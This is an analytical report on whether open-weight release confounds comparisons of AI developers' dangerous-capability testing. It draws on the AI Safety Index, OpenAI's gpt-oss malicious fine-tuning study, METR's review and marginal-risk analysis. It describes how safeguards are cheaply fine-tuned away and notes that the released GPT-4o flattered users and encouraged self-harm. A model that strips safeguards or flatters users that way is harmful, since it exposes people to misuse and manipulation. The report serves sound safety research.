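# Open-Weight Release as a Confound in Comparing AI Developers' Dangerous-Capability Testing

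## The gap in reported testing and the two explanations for it

AI developers differ in how they distribute their models and in how much they publish about the harm those models could do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep their strongest models on their own servers, sell access to them, and publish long documents about tests in biology, cyberattack and related fields. DeepSeek and Z.ai in China and Mistral in France let anyone download their strongest models and publish almost nothing about such tests. Alibaba lets anyone download many of its models, but not its best, and publishes just as little. For years, Meta let anyone download its best models and published few details of its testing. In 2026, it did not offer a new model for download and described its tests of that model at length.

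There are two main explanations for the gap. One is that the companies that report little testing have weak links to the researchers who worry about catastrophic risks from AI, so nobody inside pushes for the tests. The other is that releasing a model's weights changes what the tests are for, which gives a company less reason to run them, or reason to run different ones. The explanations could both be true, and they are hard to separate because most of the companies with weak links also release their models' weights.

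### Terms

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) uses "open-weight" only for models whose weights anyone can download, modify and fine-tune, which means train further on new data. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's own service or programming interface. They can therefore remove built-in limits from an open-weight model but not from a closed one. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", since developers of "open" models often keep their training data and code private. A model's release mode is whether it is open-weight or closed, and one company may use both modes.

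Safeguards, the AI counterpart of the speed limiter, consist of training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring users.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, chiefly in biology and chemistry, cyberattack, automated AI research, or loss of control, where a model deceives or sabotages the people who run it. Evaluators often test a helpful-only variant, a version without refusal training, because refusals reveal little about what the model can do.

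Safety-community ties are a developer's links to AI safety researchers and organisations through staff, funding, advisers, evaluators or shared commitments. Developers with these ties may be more likely than most to test their models for dangerous capabilities and document the results.

The last two terms come from the study of cause and effect. A confounder is a factor that influences both a supposed cause and its outcome, creating or distorting an association between them. For example, larger towns have more fire engines and more fires, so town size creates an association between the two even though the engines don't start the fires. A mediator is a factor through which a cause produces part of its effect. For example, a wet spring can raise the price of bread by reducing the harvest, which is the mediator.

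### How the AI Safety Index works

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fullest side-by-side comparison of developers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes it twice a year. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The Risk Assessment domain includes an indicator on dangerous-capability evaluations.

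The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026. Most of it was public: system cards (the technical documents that accompany a model's release), research papers, company policies, interviews and press reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, but xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

Staff then sorted the evidence into sheets, one per domain, and gave them to seven outside experts. Each reviewer gave companies a letter grade for a whole domain, using their own judgment to weigh the indicators. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get each domain score, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall grade. Reviewers did not score individual indicators, so no company has a grade for dangerous-capability evaluations, only staff notes on what it published.

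The panel gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for Risk Assessment, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral each got an F, which the grading scale defines as no credible assessment. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), found a "clear divide" between the same top three and the other developers it reviewed.

### What developers reported

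The tables below condense the notes behind the grades, which are more useful here than the grades themselves. "Yes" means that the developer described at least what it tested. The release column draws on the Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning* (2025), a sheet listing which companies published the weights of their leading models, and on its 2026 counterpart.

For the edition of late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found the following.

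| Developer and model | Release | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | AI research | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | closed | yes (biology only) | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | closed | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| xAI, Grok 4 | closed | yes | yes | none | yes |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | closed | none | none | none | none |
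| Meta, Llama 4 | open-weight | claimed, without scope or method | yes, briefly | none | none |
| DeepSeek, R1 | open-weight | none | none | none | none |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | open-weight | no details | none | none | none |

By July 2026 every company had a newer model under review, and the institute had added Mistral.

| Developer and model | Release | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | AI research | Misalignment |
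|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | closed | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | closed | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Meta, Muse Spark | closed | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | closed | yes | yes | none | yes |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | closed | none | none | none | none |
| DeepSeek, V4 | open-weight | none | none | none | none |
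| Z.ai, GLM-5 | open-weight | no details | benchmark score only | none | none |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | open-weight | none | none | none | none |

The "yes" entries differ a good deal in depth. OpenAI reported testing GPT-5.5 on 350 unpublished questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, 15 simulated computer networks to attack, and 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research to diagnose. It also reported results from several outside testers. Anthropic had nine biology and two chemistry experts try to get weapons-relevant help from Claude Opus 4.7. For Grok 4.1, xAI mostly reported scores on existing question sets and did not state which risk tier the model falls into. One member of the panel found "gaping holes" in xAI's account. The Future of Life Institute wrote "Not Mentioned" in every risk area for DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3.

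GLM-5 is an unusual entry. Z.ai reported that the model scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software, but presented the score as a measure of skill and not as part of any risk assessment. Anthropic ran the same benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 and reported the result in a discussion of cyber risk, alongside an attack simulation by a government institute. Running the benchmark therefore counts as a dangerous-capability evaluation only if the developer also considers what the score implies for releasing the model.

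In July 2026, five of the six developers with a closed flagship reported tests, while none of the three with an open-weight flagship reported any that belonged to a risk assessment. In late 2025, four of five developers with closed flagships and one of three with open-weight flagships reported tests. The open-weight developer was Meta, whose account of Llama 4 was thin. These counts are very small and depend on looking only at flagships. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Alibaba all publish weights of lesser models, which the tables leave out.

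The gap doesn't appear on every Risk Assessment indicator, either: OpenAI and Mistral look the same on two of them. For any company's 2026 flagship, the institute found no human uplift trials, in which researchers compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without a model's help. It also found no independent review of any company's own evaluations.

### Two explanations

The developers that report the most tests also have the most visible connections to safety organisations, so one explanation is that the connections probably produce the testing. The 2026 evidence on testing before release is consistent with this. OpenAI named as outside testers Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, SecureBio, Irregular, and the American and British government institutes. Anthropic named the British institute, and Google DeepMind and Meta both named Apollo Research.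 The Future of Life Institute could not name an outside tester for DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral.

This explanation is partly circular, because hiring an outside evaluator raises a company's score for both ties and testing. A fair assessment of the explanation would measure ties by something other than testing, such as where a company recruits, who funds and advises it, or what it has signed. xAI fits the explanation poorly however ties are measured. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, yet the company published results in biology, cyber and deception for both Grok 4 and Grok 4.1.

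The explanation from release mode has three parts:

- **Removable safeguards.** Anyone who downloads a model can strip out its safeguards, so a test of whether they hold tells the developer little about the harm the model could do in the wrong hands.
- **Marginal risk.** A developer whose model is no more capable than those already available can argue that its release adds little danger, and therefore that there is little to test for.
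- **Outside testing.** Governments, academics and companies can examine a downloaded model without asking permission, so the developer may leave the work to them.

Few people dispute that the safeguards on open-weight models are easy to remove. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, writes that users can trivially disable external safeguards that a developer ships with open weights. Özcan and colleagues point out that users can also fine-tune away the safeguards inside the model at little cost, and sometimes weaken them by accident while training the model for something harmless.

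A closed developer can use a test result to set the protections around its model. Anthropic's biology tests on Claude Opus 4.7, for example, led it to require protections at or above ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels. DeepSeek cannot adjust protections in this way once V4 is on other people's computers. Before then, it can only publish the model as it is, alter it first, or withhold it.

But the same fact can also be a reason to test harder before release because, as Özcan and colleagues stress, nobody can recall weights after publication. A closed developer that discovers a problem in the second week can add a filter or withdraw the model, whereas an open-weight developer gets one chance. The release-mode explanation therefore predicts fewer tests of refusals and filters, but not necessarily less testing overall, since it may also predict more malicious fine-tuning, in which an evaluator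 acts as an attacker and trains the model to be as dangerous as possible. To explain why a developer reports no tests in any risk area, it has to rely on marginal risk and outside testing.

What one should conclude about ties also depends on where release mode sits in the chain of causes. Suppose a company starts from a belief in open-source software. It publishes its weights for that reason, hires from circles where few people work on AI safety, and has less use for tests of safeguards. Release mode is then a confounder:

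release mode → ties, and release mode → testing

Now suppose that a company's founders come from the safety community and keep its weights closed because they fear misuse. Having a closed model with safeguards to calibrate, they test it. Release mode is then a mediator:

ties → release mode → testing

The natural way to isolate the effect of ties is to compare developers with the same release mode. If the first explanation is right, this comparison is appropriate because it removes a distortion. Under the second explanation, ties contributed to the decision to stay closed, so the comparison leaves out part of their effect and makes them look less important than they are. Each explanation could hold for different companies, and we can't tell from the tables which applies to which company.

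Differences in law are another possible explanation. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they deploy a new model. The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses frontier AI risks or defines a process for assessing them. A draft standard from Shanghai lists biological weapons, deception and self-replication as high-risk capabilities, but requires evaluation only for cyberattack. The institute suggests that such differences may partly explain why Chinese companies make few voluntary safety commitments. Three of the four developers that had reported no testing as of July 2026 are Chinese, but the fourth, Mistral, is French, so Chinese rules can't be the whole reason.

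### Reported and performed testing

A blank in the tables means that staff at the Future of Life Institute found nothing published, but the developer may still have run tests. The institute acknowledges in its account of the Index's limits that it is "difficult to distinguish between poor transparency and poor strategy and implementation", because companies control what they disclose. The opposite error is also possible, since staff can't verify what companies do publish and have to take official reports as truthful.

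Z.ai illustrates both possibilities. According to the institute's notes, Z.ai released the same version of GLM-5 on which it had run its final round of safety evaluations, but gave no details of those evaluations. It evidently did some testing, but whether any of it concerned weapons or cyberattack is unknown. Z.ai also told the institute in the survey that it had commissioned no outside testing before release, which explains why none is reported. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral didn't return the survey, so it remains unclear which explanation applies to them.

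Özcan and colleagues note reports that Mistral committed to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks signatories to run state-of-the-art evaluations for systemic risks, meaning the large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. But they found that Mistral had published only a framework for moderating inputs, with no capability testing. Outsiders can't tell whether Mistral tests and keeps the results private, believes the requirement doesn't yet apply to its models, or doesn't test.

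How much a developer discloses in general helps a little in choosing between the two explanations. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academics at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their leading models, from training data to monitoring after release. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average fell from 58 to 40 between the 2024 and 2025 editions, though the criteria also changed, and that DeepSeek and Meta were among the open-weight developers with low scores. If DeepSeek discloses little about most things, its silence on dangerous capabilities is weaker evidence that it never tested for them. This argument is limited, however, because xAI scored 14, tied for last, and still published dangerous-capability results.

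Ties to the safety community could plausibly affect publication as well as testing, since safety researchers expect a system card and notice when there isn't one. Ties may also have affected the evidence, because the Future of Life Institute belongs to that community and answering its survey is itself a small tie. This matters more for the evidence on outside testing than for the tables, whose notes on dangerous-capability evaluations come mainly from model documentation. The release-mode explanation mostly concerns reasons to run tests, and is less helpful in explaining why a company would run them and not publish the results. One possible reason is that a company reporting a dangerous capability in a model it was giving away would be publicizing a hazard it could no longer control. OpenAI, by contrast, can announce that GPT-5.5 has "High" biological capability and then describe the safeguards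 that contain it.

### A grade that partly measures release mode

The overall grade also has a measurement problem, because it includes an indicator called Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning, which assesses whether a company keeps users from training the safety measures out of its models. A company that publishes its best weights does badly on this almost by definition. Lower overall grades for open-weight developers therefore partly reflect the release of their weights and can't be attributed entirely to neglect of safety.

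The 2026 notes for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral are nearly identical: each company has fully released the weights of its frontier models, without tamper-resistant safeguards (protections built to survive fine-tuning). The entries for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Alibaba all read "frontier model weights protected", and all but Anthropic's also list other models whose weights the company has released. The sheet treats these released models slightly inconsistently. In the late-2025 version, the Future of Life Institute noted that OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma lacked tamper-resistant safeguards. In the 2026 version, it dropped that remark for both but kept it for the older open models of Meta, xAI and Alibaba.

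This probably didn't lower the open-weight developers' grades much, though the exact effect is unknown because reviewers grade whole domains, not individual indicators. The indicator is one of nine in the Current Harms domain, where the Future of Life Institute calls benchmark performance the clearest dividing line. Z.ai got a C- there, the same as Alibaba, whose flagship is closed, and well above xAI's F, which reviewers tied to sexualised images made with Grok. Mistral also got an F, but it had the worst average on all four sets of safety benchmarks in the domain. GLM 5.1, a later Z.ai model, had the best average on one of them, a test of whether models refuse requests that break laws and company policies. Downloadable weights also count in a developer's favour on the domain's user privacy indicator, because they let people run a model without sending data to its developer.

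The scoring method also limits how much a penalty for open weights in Current Harms could lower a company's overall score, because each domain counts for a sixth of it. If every reviewer had marked Z.ai down by a full letter in that domain for publishing its weights, its overall score would have dropped by about 0.17 points. The gap between Z.ai (0.88) and Google DeepMind (2.01) is 1.13 points.

The dangerous-capability indicator doesn't have this problem, because it measures whether a company systematically tests frontier models before deploying them, regardless of whether it releases the weights. DeepSeek's blank entries are therefore not a penalty for openness, and entries on this indicator are more useful for comparing testing than the overall grade. A milder form of the problem appears elsewhere in Risk Assessment. The indicator on external testing counts only work that outsiders do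 before a model's public release. If a government laboratory downloads an open-weight model the day after release and spends a month attacking it, that work doesn't count toward the developer's record.

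## OpenAI's gpt-oss and testing a model whose safeguards can be removed

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI has close ties to safety researchers and keeps its best models closed, so the release shows what a developer with such ties does when it publishes weights. OpenAI tested the larger model heavily and added a kind of test designed for models that other people can modify. It would have had little reason to do this if open release made testing pointless.

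### Why safeguards fail on an open-weight model

People who download a model can leave out its filters and train away its refusals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Researchers have tried to build refusals that survive this treatment. Those who develop such defences often report that the defences withstand thousands of training examples or more. According to Casper and colleagues, however, even the best hold for only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. An attacker might still be able to remove a defence that lasted thousands of steps in minutes, for tens of dollars. The realistic aim is therefore to make removal more inconvenient, and nobody yet knows whether developers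 can make it inconvenient enough to matter.

A different approach is to filter dangerous knowledge out of the model's training data, which has substantially reduced what some models know about biological threats. It worked less well for OpenAI, which filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's own study of the model, found that it did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. Even when filtering succeeds, a model can still answer questions about a subject it never learned if someone gives it the relevant textbook.

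The developer also cannot take back an open-weight release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

### What this means for testing

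A developer can test whether a model will refuse a dangerous request and, separately, how much it could help if it didn't refuse.

The first question matters less when safeguards can be removed, though refusal tests still show how the model behaves for ordinary users and for businesses that deploy it unmodified.

The second question becomes more important. The danger from misuse is roughly the model's capability multiplied by the share of it an attacker can reach. The developer of a closed model can tolerate high capability if its safeguards keep that share low. Once the weights are public, the share is close to one, so capability determines nearly all of the danger. If the developer has underestimated the model's capability, safeguards can't make up for the mistake.

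Capability tests also have to cover more when a model's weights are open. A closed model's helpful-only variant is used for testing and stays inside the lab, but outsiders can make and share their own helpful-only variants of an open-weight model. They can also train the model to be better at a dangerous task than it was on release, and evaluators use malicious fine-tuning to find out how much better. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls such tests a necessary step before open release, on the grounds that ordinary tests reveal only the lower bound of what a modified model could do.

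If attackers will remove the safeguards anyway, that is a good argument against putting much effort into testing them. Testing the model's capabilities is still useful because they determine how much harm it could do without safeguards. Until the release, the developer can act on the results by withholding the model, retraining it, or giving access to a small group first.

Testing before release matters more when the developer cannot withdraw the model afterward. Suppose a dangerous model does the same amount of harm every month. A closed developer that notices the danger after one month and withdraws the model has allowed one month of harm. An open-weight developer that fails to catch the same danger before release allows 24 months of harm if the model remains useful to attackers for two years. With these made-up numbers, a test that catches the danger before release prevents 24 times as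 much harm for the open-weight developer.

A weaker version of the objection is sound. A test is of little use to a developer that would publish the model whatever the result, although the result could still help governments and defenders prepare. The test is also less useful if the developer already knows the answer, for example because anyone can already download clearly stronger models. Both are reasons a particular developer might skip the tests, but neither follows from safeguards being removable.

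### How much refusal tests can hide

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, measured how far a model's behaviour with safeguards differs from what it can do without them. They studied two families of open-weight models: Meta's Llama 3, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

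They took two measurements of each model before and after removing its safeguards. The first was accuracy on multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cyberattack that are related to weapons but harmless in themselves. The second was compliance, the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answered. Multiplying them gave a score for "effective dangerous capabilities":

effective capability = accuracy × compliance

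The safety gap is the score without safeguards minus the score with them.

Llama 3's accuracy on biology rose from about 55% in the smallest model to about 85% in the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Compliance changed far more. Most of the original models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the modified ones answered up to 95%. The table below uses 5% and 95% for both sizes, so its compliance figures are illustrative, not the exact results for each model.

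| | Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | Llama 3, 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Score with safeguards (5% compliance) | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Score without safeguards (95% compliance) | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Safety gap | about 0.5 | about 0.77 |

Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap grows with model size in both families. This growth nearly follows from how the gap is calculated. If compliance is near zero before safeguards are removed and nearly complete afterwards, the gap roughly equals accuracy, which is higher in larger models because they know more. The growth therefore doesn't mean that safeguards get worse as models get larger.

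The row of scores with safeguards matters more for a developer deciding what to test. These scores are low for both models and hardly differ, even though one model has far more knowledge than the other. A developer that ran only this test on each new model would conclude that little had changed. The main exception was the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which answered many more dangerous requests than the other models in its family before anyone modified it.

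The scores are a crude measure of danger. Choosing the right answer from four options is easier than giving someone instructions that work, and a model may be worse at the dangerous questions than at the harmless ones used as proxies. The results also cover only two model families, both now old. Removing the safeguards may also reduce the quality of a model's answers. One of the two removal methods lowered accuracy on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller drops in the larger models, but the other had almost no effect.

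Open-weight developers have nevertheless tended to report on refusals. Wallace and colleagues note that developers of recent open-weight models had estimated possible harms from how often the model refused unsafe requests, and cite Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, Alibaba's report on Qwen 2.5 had a brief section showing that the model seldom complied with requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. This is a problem for the release-mode explanation, because developers who had adapted their testing to removable safeguards would have cut back on refusal tests and kept the capability tests, and what these developers published looks more like the reverse.

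### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI had planned to release gpt-oss in July 2025, but the week before the launch its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed it for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes his explanation that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI released the model on 5 August. The only public evidence of why it was delayed is what OpenAI's staff said at the time, but their explanation fits the argument that irreversible releases need more testing beforehand.

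OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes tests guided by two questions. The first, about the model's absolute level of danger, was whether an attacker could train gpt-oss-120b to reach the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. The second, about marginal risk, was whether releasing the model would significantly advance what people could already do in biology with open-weight models.

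The framework covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in biology if it could give novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI first tested the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b in all three areas and found it below High in each. It then applied malicious fine-tuning in biology and cyberattack. It left out self-improvement because the model was far from High there and more training seemed unlikely to change that.

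Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They made one version of gpt-oss that almost never refused, another with access to a web browser that was trained to be as good as possible at biology, and a third trained to be as good as possible at cyberattack. OpenAI didn't release any of them.

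#### Biology

For comparison, the team used o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged below High, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. The table summarises how the biology-trained version of gpt-oss did on the four main biology tests.

| Test | Task | Expert score | Above expert score? | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
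|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | multiple-choice questions on know-how that is rarely written down | 80% | no | one point better | level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | find the error in a published laboratory procedure | 54% | no | worse | slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | about 20% | yes | worse | no clear difference from any of the three |
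| TroubleshootingBench | find the error in an unpublished laboratory procedure | 36.4% | no | worse | clearly better than all three |

Testing a model with its safeguards in place can hide what it can do without them. On Gryphon Free Response, the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI released scored zero because it refused to answer, but after malicious fine-tuning, the same model did better than the human experts.

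The lead over o3 on Tacit Knowledge is too small to mean much. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts gpt-oss-120b 1.2 points behind OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of the same kind of knowledge. The results may differ because Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of the model, while the model card gives scores for the released version.

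SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than R1-0528 with a browser.

#### Cyberattack

Malicious fine-tuning helped much less with cyberattacks. Part of the test used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver has to break into a system to find hidden text. On the professional-level challenges, the modified model scored three points below o3, and its improvement over the original was within the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for an attacker searching public code but would probably attract attention on a live system.

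Malicious fine-tuning probably had little effect on the cyber tasks for two reasons. The original gpt-oss never refused them, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures were also general, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too soon, and it had already been trained extensively in the skills needed to avoid them. Malicious fine-tuning therefore reveals most when safeguards were hiding a capability, and a developer can't know whether they were before running the test.

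#### The decision to release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, even after malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI also found that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to the modified gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues write that the findings "contributed to" the decision to release the model but were not the only basis for it.

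OpenAI gave the extra training only to gpt-oss among the open-weight models it compared. With the same training, R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking would probably have scored higher, so the results are more likely to overstate gpt-oss's marginal risk than to understate it. But the study could underestimate gpt-oss's absolute danger, because the team used fairly little training data and simple tools, and didn't try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

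The marginal-risk finding also depended on timing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, and SecureBio found the modified gpt-oss generally stronger than that model. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the work, and when OpenAI added them to the comparison, they proved competitive. Other companies' releases therefore made OpenAI's release look safer, and at least one of those companies, Alibaba, had reported no comparable test of its models. Wallace and colleagues warn that if every developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than the last one, a series of small increases can add up to a dangerous level. They recommend considering absolute risk as well.

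### METR's review of the method

Before it finished the tests, OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to criticise the method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates what AI systems can do. In October 2025, METR published an account of its part in the review.

OpenAI had said it would consider only recommendations about drawing out dangerous capabilities or adding tests, and only if they concerned catastrophic risk and OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR met the researchers and received an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on a modified o4-mini. The draft's results were also for o4-mini, so METR gave its advice before OpenAI had run the main experiments on gpt-oss.

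METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in published laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3 had been close to the High threshold and had outscored human experts on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so a model's score on that test alone could determine whether OpenAI classified it as High. METR asked for extra checks on the test and for training material that resembled it more closely. OpenAI found that an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, corrected it, and retested every model. It also added material on finding errors in laboratory procedures to the malicious fine-tuning.

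OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's breakdown adds up to eight. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations that the three reviewers made in total. For example, it declined to rerun every test with a setup that picks the best of several attempts, because it expected little gain.

METR considered five of its six urgent recommendations implemented. OpenAI only partly met the sixth, a request for clear criteria for calling a model High. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but didn't reveal what they were or how it had chosen them. The public case for releasing gpt-oss is that it is generally no more capable than o3, which is below High, so gpt-oss must be below High too. Outsiders can examine the evidence for the comparison with o3, but without the thresholds they have to trust OpenAI that o3 is below High.

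METR says it didn't assess gpt-oss's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. It also says OpenAI didn't ask it to judge whether the thresholds were well justified, or to consider actors with more resources than the study assumed. METR's example of such an actor is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate purposes and then publishes the result for others to build on. This could happen only with an open-weight model, and the study doesn't cover it.

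The review was not fully independent, either. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the review's text. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published study, though it says its conclusions did not change. Even so, this is more outside scrutiny of a company's own tests than the Future of Life Institute found for any 2026 flagship, open or closed. But the institute was looking for independent reviews and might not have counted this one.

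### How far OpenAI's example extends

The gpt-oss release shows that a developer can publish weights and still test heavily for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's ties stayed the same while its release mode changed, and it responded by adding malicious fine-tuning to its usual biology and cyberattack tests. Anyone who claims that open release makes such testing pointless has to explain why OpenAI thought otherwise.

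The case is much weaker evidence about what other developers would do, because OpenAI could test gpt-oss more cheaply than most. It already had a framework that defined the risk areas, an internal group to review the results, and biology questions that specialists had helped to write. It had also made helpful-only versions of earlier models and could compare gpt-oss against o3. A company without these resources would have to hire staff, commission questions and recruit experts to set a human baseline before it could run the same study.

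But cost doesn't excuse running no tests at all. Dombrowski and colleagues did nearly all of their work on a single machine with eight high-end chips, and they published their tools for developers to use. Their approach mostly reveals what a model already knows and does little to simulate an attacker who adds new skills, but a developer would still learn much more from it than from a refusal test.

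OpenAI also had less to lose from a bad test result than DeepSeek did. Its closed models were months ahead of gpt-oss and brought in customers whether or not gpt-oss appeared, so it could postpone or even cancel the release. DeepSeek's flagship is its open-weight model, so a result that gave it reason not to publish would threaten its main product. The incentive not to look for dangerous capabilities therefore comes from the business model as much as from open-weight release.

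OpenAI also did not test gpt-oss in every area where it tests closed models. The model card has no section on deception or sabotage, although OpenAI reported misalignment tests for GPT-5, its closed flagship of the same period. Open-weight release might have been a reason to do more of this testing, since nobody can monitor how a downloaded model behaves. OpenAI may have thought the testing unnecessary for a weaker model.

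Other developers didn't do the same, at least at first. Casper and colleagues chose ten open-weight model families released in 2025, one per organisation, that were widely downloaded as of that October. They searched the documentation for safety techniques specific to open weights, including tests of what a model can do after someone has tampered with it. Only OpenAI reported such tests. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai did not, and neither did Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA or IBM. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some may have run tests without publishing them. All ten organisations had released their weights, so release mode can't explain why OpenAI was the exception. Ties to the safety community might, though Google's evidently didn't lead it to run the same tests.

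## Meta's Llama and Code World Model releases and the marginal-risk argument

OpenAI judged gpt-oss partly by comparing it with open-weight models that anyone could already download. In 2025, Meta relied almost entirely on the same kind of comparison to justify releasing the weights of Code World Model, a model for writing and reasoning about code. The marginal-risk argument is that a developer has little to test for if its new model gives attackers nothing they don't already have. This argument can justify lighter testing of some models, but a developer has to run tests to find out which ones.

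### How marginal risk works

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out the idea in a form that US officials later cited. One of the 25 authors worked at Meta. They define marginal risk as the misuse risk that open-weight models add to what closed models and older technologies, such as web search, already make possible:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

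Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt some kind of attack. Twenty would succeed with only a search engine, and 50 would succeed with the best open-weight model already online. The table uses these made-up numbers to show what two possible new models would add.

| | Successes with the new model | Added to search alone | Added to the best existing open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker new model | 45 | 25 | 0 |
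| Stronger new model | 60 | 40 | 10 |

Releasing the weaker model adds no successful attacks because attackers already have something better. Releasing the stronger model adds 10 a year if the baseline includes existing AI models and 40 if it doesn't, so the choice of baseline changes how dangerous the model looks.

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from threat modelling in computer security. For each kind of misuse, an analyst should:

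1. identify the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources
2. establish how much risk exists without open-weight models
3. establish what defences exist without them
4. look for evidence that open-weight models add risk, given the answers so far
5. consider how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Marginal-risk analysis doesn't always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Open-weight image models let non-experts make such images of a specific person, and nobody can withdraw the models once they are released. Both judgements date from February 2024, and Kapoor and colleagues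 expected the risks to change as models and defences improved.

They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. They stress that these studies may still be right, but don't by themselves show that open-weight models increase the risk. By the same reasoning, a developer that has made no comparison hasn't shown that its release adds little risk.

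The method also leaves out some of what dangerous-capability evaluations cover, since it deals with intentional misuse and not with scenarios in which AI systems take control. It doesn't account for unforeseen risks or weigh a release's risks against its benefits.

### Choosing a baseline

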